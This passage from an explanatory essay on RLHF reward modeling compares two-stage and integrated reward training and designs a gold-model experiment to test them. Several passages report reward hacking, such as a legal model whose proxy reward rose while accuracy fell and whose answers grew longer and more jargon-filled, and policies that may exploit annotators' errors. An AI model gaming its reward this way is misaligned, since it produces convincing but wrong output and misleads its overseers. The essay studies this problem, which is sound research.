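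The 17 reward models differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate why lineage matters. But Malik and colleagues trained them by ordinary likelihood, so the results do show that two-stage training doesn't produce a reward model that works with every policy. Reward models that were good at choosing among finished responses could be nearly useless for training a policy.

### Retraining the reward for each policy

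Defenders of integrated training can reply that developers should train a new reward model whenever the policy or the optimizer changes. Malik and colleagues similarly recommend reusing the recipe for a good reward model rather than the finished model. Sharma and colleagues likewise treat retraining a decision-focused model for each goal as the best that can be done with a restricted class of models.

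Retraining takes the least effort with best-of-N sampling, because the language model doesn't change. Suppose a developer has 16 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and obtains an accurate score for all 160,000. The developer can then estimate the true reward of any candidate reward model at any $N$ up to 16 without collecting more data, so changing $N$ takes only computing time. A new language model, however, writes different responses, which the developer has to collect and score again.

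If integrated training with PPO updates the reward 20 times and each update requires a full policy run, producing one policy takes 20 runs, while two-stage training takes one. Developers also usually try several penalties, and each penalty counts as a different optimizer. Testing five would therefore take 100 runs instead of five. If each update needs 1,000 new judgments, those tests would also require up to 100,000 judgments, while a two-stage developer could use one dataset throughout. Continuing from the previous policy instead of restarting would save much of the computation, but the HalfCheetah results are a reason to check that the finished reward can still train a policy from scratch.

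So the reply works best for an organization that trains both the reward model and the language model, deploys few policies and can afford to collect new judgments. It works less well for a public reward model, because users may apply that model to language models its developer has never seen.

Decision-aware reward training fails if the strength of optimization changes after deployment and nobody retrains the reward. A user may draw 64 responses where the developer planned for four, or another company may continue training the policy on the same reward. The developer may not know this is happening and may have no access to the new outputs. Some systems also spend more computation on harder prompts, so there is no single strength to train for. A developer can limit the number of samples or training steps, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' advice implies, but only while it controls the system.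 Otherwise, the reward has to be good over a range of strengths from the beginning, which means accepting some loss at each one.

### Which method loses more

A two-stage reward model faces the same changes, so the objection succeeds only if integrated training loses more from them than it gains beforehand. Suppose integrated training is ahead by $a$ in the setup it was trained for and behind by $b$ in others. If a fraction $q$ of the use takes place in the training setup, integrated training is better on average when

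$$q\,a > (1-q)\,b$$

In the navigation task, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is about 236, so the training goal would have to apply more than 99.5% of the time for decision-focused training to be better. In the cancer simulator, decision-focused training is ahead under both the training goal and the range, so it is better whatever $q$ is. In the mountain car task, it is behind under both. Three small tasks with a dynamics model can't show which case is typical for language models, but they rule out the claim that decision-focused training always transfers worse.

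The likelihood model's success in the navigation task also depended on the data. It estimated a step length of 3.25 because the policy that collected the data stepped right and up equally often. If that policy had stepped right 60% of the time, the estimate would have been 2.9. At a height of 10, the model would then have predicted 12.9, just under the limit, and the agent would have taken the same disastrous step as with the decision-focused model. Likelihood training doesn't account for future goals either. It transfers well when the comparisons or observations happen to cover what matters in the new setup, and a developer who expects a change can collect data for it under either method.

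## An experiment that could decide between the two methods

Experiments so far have lacked a controlled comparison of the two methods. A laboratory could run one by using a large reward model in place of people, which would let it measure true reward directly and generate as many labels as needed. The comparison should include two improved versions of two-stage training. Integrated training learns from judgments of the trained policy's own outputs, and those judgments might help a reward model fitted by likelihood just as much.

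### A large reward model in place of annotators

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced this setup because careful measurement takes more human labels than they could afford. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the average gold score followed

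$$\text{Best-of-}N:\; R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{PPO}:\; R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted coefficients that differ between the optimizers. Under best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at $a^2/4b$ when $d = a/2b$, and then falls. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. Halving $b$ alone would double both the peak score and the distance at which it comes. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to $N = 1{,}000$, then successfully tested it up to $N = 60{,}000$.

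*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares a small model imitating a powerful gold model to a developer's reward model imitating a very large "human" one. The setup doesn't require huge models. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) used a gold model with 13 billion parameters, a reward model with 3 billion and a policy with 1 billion, and tested both PPO and best-of-N sampling.

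### The four factors

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Training method | Two-stage; two-stage with fresh data; two-stage with weights; integrated |
| Misspecification | The reward model sees all of the gold model's features, a quarter, a sixteenth or a sixty-fourth |
| Optimizer | Best-of-4, best-of-64, best-of-1,024; policy gradient at three KL budgets |
| Policy | The one used in training; a larger one from the same family; one from another family |

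That makes 288 combinations. Each finished reward model also needs testing with optimizers other than its own.

Varying misspecification without changing anything else is difficult. Smaller reward models are realistic, but they may also learn less from the same labels. A cleaner approach uses the features in the gold model's last layer, which computes the score as their weighted sum. A reward model given all these features can match the true reward exactly by learning only the weights, and withholding features makes it misspecified. Since gold labels are easy to produce, the laboratory can train both methods on very large datasets to estimate $\delta$, the gap between their limiting regrets. It should then repeat the main comparison with ordinary reward models of several sizes.

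The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 0.6 for best-of-4, 3.2 for best-of-64 and 5.9 for best-of-1,024. The laboratory shouldn't reuse these values as policy-gradient budgets, because Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N does for the same improvement. A pilot run with two-stage training could instead find the KL divergence at which true reward peaks, and the laboratory could set one budget below that value, one near it and one above it.

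Aouad and colleagues' theoretical work suggests a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. This gives a rough idea of where to look. With 20,000 comparisons and a $p$ of one in 1,000, the budget is about 3.0, close to that of best-of-64.

The policy from another family is probably the hardest test. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, so a larger model from the same family may behave much like the original. But Malik and colleagues found large losses when the policy and the reward model came from different language models.

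### Four methods with the same number of labels

Each method gets 20,000 comparisons:

- Plain two-stage training spends all of them on pairs of responses from the reference policy and fits the reward model once.
- Fresh-data training starts with 4,000 such pairs. It then trains a policy, collects 2,000 comparisons of that policy's responses and refits the reward model by likelihood to everything collected so far. It does this eight times.
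- Weighted training uses the same 20,000 pairs as plain two-stage training, but gives more weight to pairs whose responses score highly under a first fit.
- Integrated training collects data on the same schedule as fresh-data training, but uses the comparisons to estimate how well the induced policy does and adjusts the reward model to improve it.

The starting batch is 4,000 because Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

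The experiment must include fresh-data training because newer comparisons can help even if the objective doesn't change. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a PPO run over distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the rounds' distances sum to $d$.

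*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy. Gold scores improved over four rounds, though most methods gained little after the third. The best results came from training each reward model on the data from all rounds so far, but this meant using four times as many labels in the fourth round as in the first. The benefit of fresher data therefore can't be separated from the benefit of more data. Fixing the total at 20,000 comparisons avoids this problem.

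Weighted training tests whether a developer can get the benefit from existing labels. Zhang and colleagues give a reason to expect some benefit, since errors among the highest-scored responses do the most damage under strong optimization. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also separated the objective from the data. Their reward repair did worse in every task when they replaced their loss with the standard one. Methods that used their loss but collected comparisons differently didn't match the full method's data efficiency, except in traffic control.

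The strictest check requires no new labels. After integrated training finishes, the laboratory fits a reward model by likelihood to the exact comparisons collected during that training, once with weights and once without. Any advantage that integrated training still has over these two models can't come from the data.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Each method should train only on comparisons, not on gold scores. The laboratory should sample the comparison labels with Bradley-Terry probabilities. If it always preferred the response with the higher gold score, as Gao and colleagues did, the reward models would have a wrong model of choice as well as missing features. Sampled labels are much noisier, and in Aouad and colleagues' data, 33.6% of them contradicted the gold ranking.

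Integrated training then has to estimate a policy's value from how often its responses beat the reference policy's. This win rate differs from average true reward because a huge improvement raises it little more than a large one does. The final evaluation should therefore report both.

Researchers also mustn't use gold scores to choose settings or checkpoints. The choice of checkpoint can matter a great deal. When Raychev and colleagues compared each policy at its highest-rated checkpoint, policies trained with judges that answered without reasoning led those trained with reasoning judges by an average of 126 Elo points. By the end of training, the leading policies had lost an average of 60 points and the others 130, which would widen the lead to nearly 200. The laboratory should fix the checkpoint rule in advance and count any labels it uses for tuning toward the 20,000.

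The remaining controls can follow *EnGRICH* (2026), which trained all its policies from the same starting point, with the same prompts, settings and number of generated responses, so that only the frozen reward model differed. Policy-gradient training should also stop at a fixed KL divergence, so that a method can't gain just by shrinking its rewards. Each policy should start again from the reference policy, because Wolf and colleagues found that policies often failed to recover from early overoptimization when training continued from an earlier round. Starting over with the finished reward also exposes the retraining failures described in the previous section.

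Giving each method equal computing power is harder. Fresh-data and integrated training each require training nine policies (eight to collect comparisons and a final one), whereas plain two-stage training requires only one. The computing power this saves could be used to tune the plain method's settings. In a separate run, it should be used for a larger reward model, since a developer would have that option and Raychev and colleagues found large gains from bigger judges.

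The laboratory can save compute by starting with best-of-$N$ sampling. Aouad and colleagues generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts, about a million in total. Once the gold model has scored such a collection, researchers can reuse it for every reward model and every $N$, and can approximate the exact KL-penalized policy by reweighting the same responses. They could then concentrate policy-gradient runs, which need more compute, on the conditions where the methods differ.

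For best-of-N sampling, regret is the difference in gold score between the best of the N responses and the one chosen. For policy gradient, the laboratory can use a policy trained directly on the gold score as the benchmark. Such a policy isn't always the best available, because a slow optimizer can do better with a different reward. But the choice of benchmark doesn't change the difference between the two methods' regrets.

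### How to read the results

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Integrated training wins everywhere, including with new optimizers and policies | Training for behavior helps in itself, and the objection that it transfers badly fails |
| It wins only with its training optimizer and policy | It suits developers who retrain the reward for each policy, but not public reward models |
| It wins only above some degree of misspecification | Inevitable misspecification isn't a sufficient reason to use it; the size of the misspecification matters |
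| It beats plain two-stage training, but not the fresh-data or weighted version | The gain comes from the data, so developers should change what they label or how they weight it |
| It wins by the same margin when the reward model sees all the features | It makes up for a limited optimizer, not for misspecification |

If there is a threshold, the laboratory should repeat the comparison with 5,000 and 80,000 labels. The statistical theory predicts that a flaw half as large needs about four times as many labels before integrated training does better, so the threshold should fall as labels increase. If it doesn't change, the theory's tradeoff between bias and noise probably isn't the explanation.

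### An invented example

The following regrets are invented. They are for the training policy at one KL budget, in standard deviations of the true reward.

| Method | All features | One sixty-fourth of the features |
|---|---|---|
| Plain two-stage | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Two-stage with fresh data | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Two-stage with weights | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Integrated | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Compared with plain two-stage training, integrated training is behind by 0.04 when the reward model is correct and ahead by 0.40 when it is badly misspecified, a change of 0.44. But most of that change comes from fresher data. The better test compares integrated with fresh-data training:

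$$I = (0.62 - 0.50) - (0.18 - 0.24) = 0.18$$

$I$ is the interaction between method and misspecification. A positive value means that integrated training improves relative to fresh-data training as the reward model gets worse.

The number of runs depends on how much regret varies when the laboratory repeats everything with a new random seed. If the standard deviation between runs is $s$ and each of the four cells has $n$ runs, the standard error of $I$ is $2s/\sqrt n$. For an 80% chance of detecting the interaction at the usual 5% level, the laboratory needs about

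$$n \approx \left(\frac{5.6\,s}{I}\right)^2$$

runs per cell. With $s = 0.1$ (also invented), that is about 10 per cell, or 40 in all. Each run trains nine policies, for a total of 360. Three runs per cell, which Wolf and colleagues describe as the number commonly reported, would reliably detect only an interaction of about 0.32 or more. Wolf and colleagues' own eight would detect about 0.20. Giving both methods the same seeds, prompts and starting labels would help. If this made their regrets correlate at 0.5, about five runs per cell would be enough.

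With 288 combinations, some differences will look large by chance. The laboratory should name the main comparison before it starts and treat the others as exploratory.

### Errors in the gold model and in people

An experiment with a gold model can't test errors in human judgment, because it treats the gold model's scores as the true reward. If the gold model overrates a confident but false answer, the experiment counts a policy that gives this answer as a success. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people actually want. They add that the setup may not carry over to real use, for instance because reward models are substantially correlated with one another.

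Raychev and colleagues likewise warn that their 32-billion-parameter evaluator isn't an independent measure of writing quality. It was trained on Reddit votes and belongs to the same model family as the judges and policies it evaluates. They suggest that fine-tuned judges might revert to their original models' preferences on unfamiliar text. The evaluator might then favor a judge that shares its preferences, though they didn't test this.

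When the laboratory repeats the experiment with ordinary reward models, it should therefore use a gold model from a different family and have another independent model compare the final policies. This will take many comparisons, because Raychev and colleagues' second judge split only 42 to 38, and distinguishing that rate from an even split would take about 3,100.

The setup also favors integrated training, because the gold model it learns from later scores it. With human labels, it could learn to exploit annotators' errors. If integrated training did worse under a gold model despite this advantage, that would be strong evidence against it, but if it did better, the result would still need confirmation from people.

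A panel of careful raters could provide some of that confirmation. They should have time to check facts, and they shouldn't know which method produced a response or have supplied any training labels. Telling a 55% win rate from 50% takes about 800 comparisons, or 2,400 judgments if three raters judge each one, so the laboratory could afford this only for a few pairs of policies. The most useful test would be to train policies with both methods on quick human judgments and have the careful panel compare their responses. If the quick raters preferred the responses from integrated training but the panel preferred those from the other method, integrated training would be amplifying the quick raters' errors.

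A cheaper version would add a known bias, such as a bonus for length, to the gold labels during training and remove it for the final scores. This would show how each method responds to that bias, but not which biases people have.

Tasks with checkable answers don't need a trusted judge. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on a proxy reward and checked its answers on 320 held-out examples. The proxy reward rose during training, but accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on only four. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon, which could easily raise the score from a learned judge model.

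A developer who can check every answer could train on the checks directly and wouldn't need a reward model. In the experiment, the laboratory would use the checks only to score the final policies. This would show whether integrated training makes answers more correct or only more convincing, but not whether the result extends to advice or fiction, where nobody can check the answer.
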